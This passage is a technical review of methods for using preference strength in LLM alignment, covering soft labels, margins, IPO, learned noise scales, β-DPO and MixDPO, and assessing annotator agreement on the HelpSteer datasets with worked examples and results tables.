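Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, and the model's target probability for the preferred response is 0.75 for a mild vote and 0.95 for a strong one. The mean target for A is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47. The loss is linear in the target, so only this mean affects the best-fitting score gap between A and B, which is ln(0.47/0.53), or about −0.12 in B's favor. Each vote counts in proportion to the distance of its target from one half, so a strong vote is worth 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 mild ones. B wins narrowly because there are only 1.5 mild votes for each strong one. If the target for a strong vote were 0.85 instead, A would lead by 0.04. Since no target can exceed 1,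 a strong vote can never count for more than two mild votes at 0.75, whereas weighting each vote's loss by strength has no such limit.

### Targets from quality ratings

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, compute the soft label from the difference m between two quality scores:

p = σ(γ · m).

The target gap is therefore γ · m, with the scale γ tuned on validation data. The method works for reward models and DPO. The two datasets were UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated each response from 1 to 10, and SHP, where the scores came from Reddit users' votes on replies. The table shows scores from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, for two sizes of Google's Gemma model.

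| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | Margin matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Margin matching made little difference with GPT-4's ratings but a large difference with Reddit's votes. On the Reddit data, DPO left the larger model worse than it was before DPO training. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, so treating every pair as a clear win does more damage. On RewardBench, margin matching raised the larger model's average from 73.0% to 75.6%, though its accuracy on safety fell from 73.7% to 71.1%.

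These comparisons lack a run with the same soft label on every pair, which would also keep gaps finite but use no information about strength. *GRAM* (2025) trains a reward model with such a constant label and shows that this amounts to the Bradley-Terry loss plus a regularization term. It also finds the constant label critical to the model's performance. Some of the benefit of margin matching may therefore come from having finite targets rather than from information about strength.

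### Better predictions, worse text

Soft labels can produce a language model that predicts preferences well but writes worse responses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports experiments with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged each training pair, and the probability it gave to each answer served as the soft label. PaLM 2-L then compared the trained models' responses with its own, and the table shows how often the trained models won.

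| Training data | DPO | Soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, no label of 0.8 or above | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Soft labels did worst where most labels were moderate, even though they should have helped most there. Yet the model trained on soft labels was the most accurate on average at predicting PaLM 2-L's choices between plans. The DPO model's accuracy dropped from 94.0% on pairs like those in its training data to 61.6% on pairs that included a plan by GPT-4.

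The paper attributes this to a mismatch between training, where soft labels make the model reproduce the spread of preferences, and use, where a user sees only the model's most likely response. A simpler reason may be that, at a given β, a soft label limits how far the model moves from its reference, while DPO has no such limit. If the reference model is poor, stopping close to it hurts performance. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would help separate the two explanations.

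Geometric averaging, the method the paper proposes, replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. The DPO loss becomes

−log σ((2p − 1) · d).

At d = 0 the pull is p − 1/2, the same as with a soft label. The methods diverge as d moves away from 0, because this pull shrinks but never reverses. A label of 0.5 removes the pair from training. On the ten votes, the best-fitting gap is −0.25, twice as far towards B as with soft labels.

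In runs far longer than ordinary DPO training, the formula would, oddly, give weaker preferences larger final gaps. Labels of 0.75 and 0.95 multiply the gaps by 0.5 and 0.9. In the example with two independent features, the pair labeled 0.75 would end with 1.8 times the gap of the pair labeled 0.95.

### Labels that are right on average

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, justify soft labels statistically. They treat each annotator as a random draw from a population. Let q be the share of the population that prefers A, and let Z be an annotator's answer, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. They assume only that Z equals q on average across annotators.

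They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Individual labels can likewise be crude if their average is accurate. If q is 0.8 and annotators can answer only 0, 0.5 or 1, the average is 0.8 when 60% answer 1 and 40% answer 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that some mix of answers averages to q whenever q lies within the range of the available labels. Apple's labels run from 0.05 to 0.95, so they cannot average 0.98.

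Because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, its average depends only on q. On this theory, graded labels and plain choices would train the same reward model given unlimited data, and the advantage of graded labels is that each one is less noisy. In the ten-vote example, plain choices estimate q as 0.60 with a standard error of 0.15, and graded labels estimate it as 0.47 with a standard error of 0.11. If the assumption held, the difference between the two estimates would be sampling error.

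Liu and colleagues express the benefit through Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Give each of n training examples a random sign ε, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is

R = average of (1/n) · max over models of (ε₁ · loss₁ + … + εₙ · lossₙ),

where the average runs over the signs and over possible datasets. In a standard bound, a model's expected loss on new data exceeds its training loss by at most 2R + √(log(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller R makes the training loss a more reliable guide. The argument that graded labels reduce R, or at least do not raise it, has four steps.

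1. Take a soft label of 0.75 and toss a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The result is a binary label with the same average, so a plain choice is statistically a soft label with an extra coin toss.
2. For fixed signs and a fixed model, the signed sum of losses is linear in the labels.
3. The maximum of several linear functions is convex. Averaging the maximum over the coin tosses therefore gives at least as much as taking the maximum once with the averaged labels, which are the soft labels.
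4. Averaging over signs and datasets preserves the inequality, so R is no larger for soft labels than for binary ones.

The theorem does not say how large the reduction is, and a lower bound on error would be needed to guarantee that accuracy improves.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues scored about 77,000 pairs with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They divided the gap between the two scores in each pair by 6.67, so that the resulting probabilities clustered around 0.6 to 0.7, and treated these probabilities as the true shares. They then used them to draw random labels on scales of two, three or five levels, and trained small reward models on the labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

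| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 0, 0.5 or 1 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a single neutral level. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the four kinds of label gave results within about half a point of each other. With a hinge loss, the four kinds ranked in the same order on RewardBench, but the differences were smaller.

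The experiment supports the theorem but provides little evidence about human ratings, because the labels satisfied the assumption by construction. The plain choices were also unusually noisy, since at a probability of 0.65 the random draw reverses the teacher's preference in 35% of cases. The exact probabilities passed on the judgment of a model that led the RewardBench ranking at the time. Liu and colleagues connect their result to knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's probabilities.

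A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With no ties, the models were badly overconfident. Making a quarter of the pairs ties cut the cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. The ties mostly corrected the size of the gaps between the scores of paired responses, rather than which response scored higher. RewardBench accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma, and larger shares of ties brought no steady improvement.

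### One person's view and everyone's

The main objection to soft labels is that one annotator's rating of how much better a response is doesn't measure how many people would agree. If "slightly better" is converted to a label of 0.75, the label implies that a quarter of people would choose the other response. But an annotator might also choose "slightly better" when the responses differ only by a typo, and almost nobody would prefer the one with the typo. When two legal analyses conflict, an annotator may mark one "much better" although experts are evenly split.

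Liu and colleagues say that their assumption is no stricter than the usual one for plain choices. That is hard to accept. If annotators are random draws from the population, the share who choose A equals q on average by definition. Graded labels need the numbers to come out right as well. Suppose a share q prefers A and everyone, on both sides, gives a preference of the same strength, with soft label p. The average label for A is then

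1/2 + (2p − 1)(q − 1/2),

which equals q only if p = 1 or the population is evenly split. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.75, the average is 0.6. The loss has counted the disagreement twice, once because 30% chose B and again because each vote for A already allows for dissent. Galton's contestants were all estimating the weight of the same ox, whereas annotators who report their own preferences are not estimating anyone else's.

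Soft labels cause the opposite error from a margin. In the 70–30 example with only slight preferences, a margin of 1 raises the gap from 0.85 to 1.43, while a soft label of 0.75 lowers it to 0.41. Lowering the gap is reasonable if strength means the size of a difference, since everyone said the difference was small, but σ(d) then no longer predicts how people will choose. Afsharrad and colleagues object more generally that soft labels come with no model of how annotators assign strength levels.

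Liu and colleagues propose asking annotators to predict how many people would prefer a response. Annotation guidelines could state that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer it. The number in the loss would then match the annotator's estimate, and one accurate forecaster could replace many voters. However, the labels would no longer measure how much better a response is. The typo would get a label near 1, while a serious medical error that most readers miss might get one below a half. A developer who wants to know which errors matter most would have to ask that separately. Forecasts can also share a bias, which averaging does not remove. Whether existing labels such as "much better" predict agreement would have to be tested.

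### Regression on the gap

A regression loss sets the target on the gap directly. The best-known example, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the same target for every pair. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts how Azar and colleagues designed IPO because DPO can move too far from the reference model and end up always giving the same response. IPO maximizes

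(average probability that a response from π beats one from a fixed model μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

DPO uses a reward where IPO uses the win probability. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out that this reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL penalty, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes how the best model under IPO also depends on which responses are sampled as opponents in the dataset.

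For a dataset of pairs, the objective leads to the loss

(d − 1/2)²,

in the form given by *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), with d computed from implicit rewards. When votes on a pair conflict, the best-fitting gap is the share that prefers A minus one half. The ten votes give 0.1 in favour of A. A unanimous vote gives 0.5, where DPO's best-fitting gap would be infinite.

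IPO can use strength by setting its target to p − 1/2, which gives 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15 for Apple's four levels and −0.03 for the ten votes. In the study of geometric averaging, this version had a lower win rate than ordinary IPO on four of six datasets and a higher one on two. IPO itself has had mixed results. In the same study, it beat DPO on summaries and dialogue, but on everyday plans it won 56.2% of comparisons while DPO won 83.2%. In Kim and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, IPO scored 6.50 on MT-Bench, below both DPO and the model before preference training.

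A finite target can also be too small to correct the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can meet IPO's target exactly and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. If the reference model makes the rejected response e^20 times as likely as the preferred one, then at β = 0.1, IPO's target reduces that factor only to e^15. At the same β, a soft label of 0.75 reduces it to about e^9, and a soft label of 0.95 makes the preferred response more likely.

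Other methods use as their target the gap g between a reward model's scores for the two responses. Reward-distilled DPO minimizes (d − g)². REBEL minimizes the same squared difference but trains in rounds, measuring change from the model at the start of each round. Nvidia's reward-aware preference optimization, in the version used for Nemotron-4, is margin matching with a reward model as the rater. It matches probabilities instead of gaps, using the soft label σ(η · g), where η is a scale factor.

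If a language model matched g on every pair of possible responses, it would be the optimum π\* from the derivation of DPO, so regression on g has the same target as reinforcement learning with that reward. It also reproduces the reward model's mistakes and its scale. A gap of 20, which plain Bradley-Terry training can produce, would require a change of 200 in the log of the relative probability at β = 0.1. Human strength labels affect these methods only if the developer used them to train the reward model. Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal DPO uses the same squared loss with an annotator's price in place of g.

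### Beyond the target

The table compares the pull on a single "slightly better" pair. The last column uses half the squared distance from 1.10, the target gap of a 0.75 soft label.

| Current gap | Plain | Margin of 1 | Soft label of 0.75 | Geometric averaging | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.09 | −1.90 |
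| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | −0.25 | 0.02 | −4.90 |

A margin keeps widening the gap however large it gets, though the push becomes weak. A soft label p narrows a gap that is too large, but with a force of at most 1 − p, which is 0.25 for a slight preference and 0.05 for a strong one. The squared loss pushes harder the further the gap is from its target, so a few pairs with extreme gaps can dominate a training step.

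This matters most for weak pairs. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If the dataset still labels one response as preferred, DPO treats the pair as a certain win, even if only 55% of people would choose that response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO as highly sensitive to noisy data because it overfits the pairs it trains on. A target keeps the gap modest but does not correct its direction, so a mislabelled "slightly better" pair still trains the model towards a gap of 1.10 in favour of the wrong response.

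For pairs that never reach their target in a short DPO run, a soft label mainly reduces the gradient, much as a small weight would. A reward model trained for several epochs can easily pass the target, so the upper limit set by the target has more effect there.

When two responses are exactly tied, a soft label of 0.5 keeps their relative probability the same as under the reference model. The geometric-averaging paper treats these updates as unnecessary and lets tied pairs drop out of training. Nath and colleagues also remove the comparison between tied responses, but their model still learns from the pair. If both responses are good, their method raises the probability of the one listed as preferred, and if both are bad, it lowers the probability of the other. This requires a separate rating for each response, because a strength label of zero doesn't distinguish two excellent answers from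 two useless ones.

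## Telling a strong preference from a low-noise one

Annotators may choose almost unanimously because the difference between two responses is large, or because the judgment involves little noise. Suppose a factual error in a medical answer creates a reward gap d of 3, but most annotators lack the training to spot it reliably, so the noise scale s is also 3. On another prompt, a typo creates a gap of 0.5, but anyone can see it, so s is 0.17. The share of annotators who choose the better response is σ(d/s), which is 73% for the medical answer and 95% for the typo. A model that assumes s = 1 for every prompt fits a gap of 1 to the medical error and 2.9 to the typo.

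DPO trains this mistake into the language model. Reinforcement learning on the true rewards would change the log of the relative probability six times as much for the medical error as for the typo. DPO, trained on these choices with one β, aims to change it about a third as much for the medical error as for the typo.

### What graded answers can add

Strength labels can break the tie, but only under an assumption about how annotators use them. With a noise scale for each prompt, the cumulative model becomes

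P(answer) = σ((t₂ − d)/s) − σ((t₁ − d)/s).

With thresholds at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, 73% of annotators can prefer A on each of two prompts while their graded answers differ. If the gap and the noise scale are both 1, 27% of annotators will answer "A much better" and 5% "B much better". If both are 3, the shares are 58% and 16%. Enough graded answers would therefore make it possible to estimate both the gap and the noise scale.

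This assumes that the thresholds stay at the same reward gaps on every prompt. If annotators require three times the gap before they say "much better" on the noisier prompt, the two sets of answers become identical. Annotators who use the scale to express confidence would do roughly that. Khorasani and colleagues found that strong labels predict that other annotators will agree, but this would be true whether strong labels mark large gaps or low noise.

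Disagreement is also not always noise. Fitting the noise scale s to the ten votes along with the gap gives an s of about 1.2 and moves the best-fitting gap only from −0.72 to about −0.8. The model then predicts 16% for "A slightly better" and 27% for "B much better", so it still cannot reproduce the split.

### Two ways to combine a margin with a scale

With one label per pair, a developer cannot fit an ordinal model to each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues instead add a scale to the margin loss. They propose two versions:

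advantage-only: −log σ(d/s − m)

whole-residual: −log σ((d − m)/s).

In the advantage-only version, the gap must exceed m · s before the loss becomes small, so a noisier prompt needs a larger gap. The margin is in units of noise, which suits labels that express confidence. In the whole-residual version, the gap must exceed m whatever the scale, and s controls how sharply the loss changes around that point. The margin is then in units of reward, which suits labels that express the size of a difference. With a margin of 1, the gap would have to exceed 3 for the medical error and 0.17 for the typo under the advantage-only loss, but 1 for both under the whole-residual loss.

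The table shows the required gap and the pull on the gap for a margin of 1.

| Scale | Required gap, advantage-only | Required gap, whole-residual | Pull at d = 0, advantage-only | Pull at d = 0, whole-residual | Pull at d = 3, advantage-only | Pull at d = 3, whole-residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.76 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

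In both versions, a large scale weakens the pull at the start of training but makes it last longer. Neither version changes the winner of the ten-vote example. With margins of 1 and 3, the advantage-only loss is lowest at 0.40 · s in favour of A, and the whole-residual loss also favours A at every scale.

### When known margins reveal the scale

A margin in fixed reward units can separate the gaps from the scale, because the margin stays the same when the gaps and the scale both double. Khorasani and colleagues prove exactly when this works. Suppose we know the score (d − m)/s for each of several comparisons of responses to one prompt, where d is the gap, m is the margin and s is the scale. These scores determine the scale and every gap unless we can assign each response a number h such that every margin equals h(preferred) − h(rejected).

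Three responses, A, B and C, show how this works.

1. Annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each time with a margin of 1.
2. The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.
3. The gap between A and C must equal the other two gaps combined. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third therefore cancels the gaps and leaves −(1 + 1 − 1)/s = −1/s.
4. The scores give 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, so s = 2. The gaps are then 2, 2 and 4.

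If the margin between A and C is 2 instead, the margins add up and cancel along with the gaps. Gaps of 2, 2 and 4 with a scale of 2 then produce the same scores as gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 with a scale of 1. So although good strength labels should ideally add up, we can infer the scale only from labels that don't, even if the only reason they don't is that three grades are too coarse to express the differences.

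A single comparison never satisfies the condition, so the theorem hardly applies to existing data. None of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2 meets it. In HelpSteer3, 644 of 22,756 prompts have more than one distinct pair, and 12 prompts meet the condition, 11 of them because the same pair appears with two different strengths. These counts exclude one record in each dataset that compares a response with itself. Even for the 12 prompts, annotators supply labels, while the theorem assumes that the scores are known.

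### Fitting the scale with pilot models

Since they cannot estimate a separate scale for each prompt, Khorasani and colleagues learn one function that predicts the scale from the prompt's features.

1. They divide the training prompts into five groups and train five pilot models with DPO and margins of 1, 2 and 3. Each pilot trains on four groups.
2. Each pilot computes the implicit reward gaps for the group it did not train on. This avoids the inflated gaps that a model produces on its own training pairs.
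3. A small neural network receives a 64-number summary of each prompt and returns a scale between 0.5 and 2. It learns to minimize the whole-residual loss on the pilots' gaps, plus a small penalty on the squared logarithm of the scale. The geometric mean of the scales over the training prompts must equal 1.
4. The researchers freeze this network and train the final language model with the resulting scales. Users of the final model need neither the pilots nor the network.

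Without the constraint on the mean, the scale tends to grow, because most gaps fall short of their margins and dividing a shortfall by a larger scale reduces the loss. In an earlier experiment that trained the scale and the language model together without this constraint, the scale averaged 1.99, and its upper limit was 2.

The same mechanism makes the fitted scale a doubtful measure of noise. The scale goes down when a pair's gap exceeds its margin and up when the gap falls short. A gap can fall short because annotators are inconsistent, but also because the task is hard for the pilot or because a strong label sets a large margin. Khorasani and colleagues therefore do not claim that the fitted scale recovers annotators' noise.

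They also tried to predict disagreement directly by training a network on the spread of individual annotators' answers. Its predictions for held-out prompts had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread. Yet a one-billion-parameter language model trained with these nearly uninformative scales still won 54.4% of comparisons with DPO, while the pilot-based scales gave 55.9% and 56.9% on the same 800 prompts. A scale can evidently accompany better results even if it contains little information about disagreement.

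Response length can also distort the fit. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so two prompts with identical gaps per token can get different scales if response lengths vary more for one of them. Khorasani and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which every per-token gap equals its margin. Their final method therefore divides each response's log ratio by the response's token count, both when fitting the scale and when training the language model. It then multiplies the result by 18.2, which is their usual β of 0.05 times the typical response length of 364.5 tokens.

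### Results on HelpSteer3

Khorasani and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 and compared each version's answers with those of a DPO model on 800 prompts. They used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to pick the better answer and counted ties as half a win.

| Method | Strength labels used | Wins against DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | Yes | 54.75% | 51.38–58.19% |
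| ODPO | Yes | 52.81% | 49.38–56.19% |
| Margin and scale, advantage-only | Yes | 53.31% | 49.87–56.69% |
| Margin and scale, whole-residual | Yes | 55.81% | 52.38–59.19% |
| SimPO | No | 58.94% | 55.56–62.38% |
| Length-normalized margin, scale fixed at 1 | Yes | 56.56% | 53.13–60.00% |
| Length-normalized margin, learned scale | Yes | 65.31% | 62.00–68.56% |

The first two rows show results for nearly the same loss. ODPO's offset in this experiment was 0.75 times the grade, with no logarithm, so its margins were a quarter smaller. Both results suggest that margins help slightly, but the experiment has no run with the same margin on every pair, so it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from strength. SimPO, which uses a constant margin, did slightly better than the length-normalized method with strength-based margins and a fixed scale, but SimPO also lacks a reference model, so this comparison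 doesn't isolate the effect of strength either.

Length normalization alone seems to add little. With the scale fixed at 1, it raised the win rate from 54.75% to 56.56%, a difference well within the uncertainty. The scale alone added about one point in the whole-residual version, although that run used a scale taken from one-billion-parameter pilots. The large gain came from combining the two. In a direct comparison, the learned-scale model beat its fixed-scale counterpart 57.69% of the time (interval 54.31–61.00%).

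This is the best-supported result in the study. The researchers chose the length-normalized method on a separate set of 400 prompts before testing it on these 800. Its answers were slightly shorter than DPO's, so a judge's bias toward long answers doesn't explain the gain. The method also did best on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, with a different judge, GPT-4.1. Its length-controlled win rate against reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo was 21.6%, compared with 17.8% for the fixed scale, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO.

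Several features of the design limit the conclusion:

- Every main result comes from one training seed. The intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs.
- The researchers tuned the baselines on the smaller model and did not fully retune them for the larger one.
- The five pilots took 1,133 updates in total, while the final model took 150, which covers about half of HelpSteer3. DPO received no comparable extra training.

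The evidence therefore supports using a learned scale in one length-normalized setup, but it does not show that the scale works by separating strong preferences from low-noise ones. Shuffling the fitted scales between prompts would help test this. If the gain remained, it could not depend on identifying which prompts are noisy.

### The two roles of β

In DPO, dividing the gap by s is the same as replacing β with β/s. The scales above therefore give each prompt its own β between 0.025 and 0.1. Kruzhilov shows that such a change does two things at once. Write Δ for the change in the log of the relative probability since the start of training, so that d = βΔ. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size

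β · σ(−βΔ).

The β inside the logistic function acts as a preference scale, setting how quickly the gradient shrinks as the model changes. The β in front multiplies every step, like a learning rate.

The two roles work against each other when β is small, which is why the model then hardly leaves its reference. Suppose training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some small value τ. Solving for Δ gives

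Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1),

which applies only when β is above 2τ. Below that value the gradient is too weak from the start. The distance moved is greatest at a β of about 4.6τ and then declines. On HelpSteer3, with a fixed learning rate and plain gradient descent, a four-billion-parameter model followed this pattern. Its final KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01.

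Large differences between trained models may barely show in the loss. Two runs on UltraFeedback, one with half the β and twice the learning rate of the other, had almost the same validation loss, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 percentage points.

Kruzhilov separates the roles by dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant:

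(1/β) · log[(1 + e^(−βΔ))/2].

This loss has the same minimum as DPO, but its gradient is σ(−βΔ), which starts at one half for every β. The developer still sets one β by hand, so the method involves no strength labels or inferences about annotators. Kruzhilov does not present it as a way to get better models, and retuning the learning rate gives standard DPO nearly the same results.

No single learning rate can make that correction when β differs between prompts. Instead, each prompt's loss can be multiplied by its scale, giving −s · log σ(d/s), so that the initial gradient with respect to d is the same for every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues' losses lack this factor, so in their short runs the learned scale may have worked mostly by giving less weight to prompts on which the pilots had fallen short of the margins. A run with the factor added would distinguish this weighting effect from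 a benefit of modelling noise.

### Scales inferred without strength labels

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, include that factor. They give each pair its own scale, learned from plain choices, and use the loss

−s · log σ(d/s) + ρ · s,

where ρ is a constant and s must stay between two limits. For each pair, a few steps of Newton's method find the s that minimizes the loss at the current gap.

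Their analysis of a pair with many votes shows how the method resolves the confound. The best scale is the lower limit when opinion is closely divided and the upper limit when it is nearly unanimous. The fitted gap is the scale times the log-odds, so with limits of 0.1 and 5 and ρ = −0.5, a 73% preference gets a gap of 0.1 and a 95% preference a gap of 14.7. The method assumes that near-unanimity means a strong preference. In the opening example, it would exaggerate the typo even more than DPO does. A noise model would instead need a large scale for the medical error and a small one for the typo.

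With one vote per pair, the scale s depends only on the model's own gap d. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to s to zero shows that the best s is proportional to |d| between its limits. At ρ = −0.5, the loss gradient with respect to d for a correctly ranked pair has a constant size of 0.2 for gaps from about 0.14 to 6.9, whereas DPO's would fall from 0.47 to 0.001 over the same range. The main effect is that training keeps widening gaps that are already large.

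Hong and colleagues report that the learned scales rise with annotators' confidence ratings in a summarization dataset, although training did not use those ratings. This is evidence that the model's gaps contain information about strength or confidence, but ordinary DPO gaps might show the same pattern. In a dialogue experiment with Llama 2 7B, a variant with a quadratic penalty on s beat the starting model 56.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% for DPO. The variant was slightly less accurate than DPO on held-out pairs (53.6% against 54.4%).

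Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, also rely on the model's gaps instead of strength labels, but they adjust in the opposite direction. For each batch of training pairs they set

β = β₀ · [1 + α · (average gap in the batch − running average gap)].

In Wu and colleagues' method, a large gap raises β, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, whereas in adaptive preference scaling it raises s, which lets the model move further away. Wu and colleagues regard these easy pairs as uninformative and likely to cause overfitting. In their motivating test, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% with pairs of similar responses, but a higher β helped when the rejected responses came from a weak model.

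On a mixture with 40% easy pairs, adjusting β for each pair lowered the win rate from DPO's 29.2% to 16.8%, while using one β per batch raised it to 34.9%. Averaging over a batch stabilizes training, but it also removes the distinction between strong and weak preferences within the batch. In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the batch-level adjustment raised the win rate from 51.5% to 55.2%, and also discarding pairs with unusual gaps raised it to 57.1%.

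Khorasani and colleagues' reproduction of β-DPO won only 8.7% of comparisons with DPO at eight billion parameters, and its answers were more than twice as long. This is probably weak evidence about the original method, because the reproduction computed the adjustment from log ratios that it had not multiplied by β. At β₀ = 0.05, that makes the adjustment 20 times as strong as in Wu and colleagues' formula.

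*MallowsPO* (2024) gives each prompt a factor that is small when opinions about the answer are likely to vary. A question like "1 + 1 = ?" gets a large factor, and an open-ended question gets a small one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* explains that the factor comes from the entropy of the language model's predictions. Again, no annotator reports how strong a preference is. *MallowsPO* reports gains over DPO but does not establish how the factor contributes to them.

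Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, do not estimate a scale for any particular pair or prompt. They treat β as a random draw from one distribution for the whole dataset and learn that distribution from plain choices. The loss on a pair is

−log[average of σ(βΔ) over draws of β].

Uncertainty about β mainly affects training on labels that the model strongly contradicts. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and the log of the relative probability has moved by 50 in the wrong direction. The pair's gradient is then about a seventh as large as under DPO with β = 0.1, because a low β makes the contradictory label unsurprising.

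On PRISM, a dataset of value-laden conversations with more than 1,500 annotators, Imai and colleagues report win rates of 59.6% and 62.3% for two versions of MixDPO and 51.1% for DPO. The gain is hard to judge, because another comparison in the paper gives the same DPO setup 58.7%. In that comparison, MixDPO reached 63.5% with a fixed log-normal distribution and between 61% and 65% with learned distributions, so learning the distribution improved results little. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the gamma version did much worse than DPO, at 58.2% against 69.3%. In Khorasani and colleagues' test, the log-normal version won 48.1% of comparisons, no better than DPO.

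Imai and colleagues also propose using the variance of β to measure how much preference strength varies in a dataset. The variance fell faster on Anthropic's data than on PRISM, which is consistent with PRISM's annotators being more diverse. But the average β also fell lower on Anthropic's data, and halving every β cuts the variance to a quarter without changing the relative spread. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would give a fairer comparison. Even that ratio would measure only how much people vary in how sharply they respond to a shared idea of quality, because MixDPO assumes that annotators agree on which response is better and differ only in sensitivity and chance. MixDPO also ignores strength labels, so its best-fitting gap for the ten votes favours A whatever distribution it learns for β.

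## How reliable human strength ratings are

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the documentation for the HelpSteer3 data, includes a pair of JavaScript programs meant to scramble a sentence. All three annotators preferred the first program, but one called it slightly better, one better and one much better. The annotator who chose "much better" thought the program followed the instructions completely, while the one who chose "slightly better" thought it still needed improvements. A developer who had asked only one of them would have trained with a margin or weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the annotator.

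### Agreement before and after filtering

The usual measure of agreement for graded comparisons is quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' answers to the same pair) / (average squared difference between answers matched at random).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the difference between two answers, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts 36 times as much as one between 1 and 2.

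Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for HelpSteer2's raw comparisons. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest ratings of each pair and dropped pairs where those three were more than two grades apart. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878, which they take as a sign of good reliability. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.890 after only the first of these two steps, with the zero-average pairs still included. The comparable HelpSteer2 figure is therefore 0.843, not the 0.878 listed beside 0.890 in the HelpSteer3 comparison.

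Random ratings would score almost as well after this filtering. If three annotators each chose one of the six answers by rolling a die, 60 of the 216 possible combinations would pass the two-grade limit, and kappa among those 60 would be 0.83. Removing the combinations whose average rounds to zero would raise kappa to 0.86.

Real annotators clearly agree more than dice would. About 90% of HelpSteer2's tasks passed the limit, against 28% for the dice, and the raw kappa for dice would be zero. The high kappas after filtering add little to that evidence. Even the 90% somewhat overstates agreement, because a pair with five ratings always passes. At least three of the five must favour the same response, and three ratings on one side are never more than two grades apart. For the same reason, the limit removes only disagreements about which response is better. If three annotators prefer the same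 response, the pair stays in the dataset however much they differ about strength.

### Agreement on strength alone

Kappa can be high even when strength labels carry no information, for example when two annotators always prefer the same response but choose a strength of 1, 2 or 3 at random.

1. The strengths have a variance of 2/3, so two independent choices have an average squared difference of 4/3.
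2. The signed answers, from −3 to 3 without zero, have a variance of 14/3. Answers matched at random therefore have an average squared difference of 28/3.
3. Kappa is 1 − (4/3)/(28/3) = 6/7, or 0.857.

HelpSteer2's raw 0.489 is what two such annotators would get if they also disagreed about direction 21% of the time.

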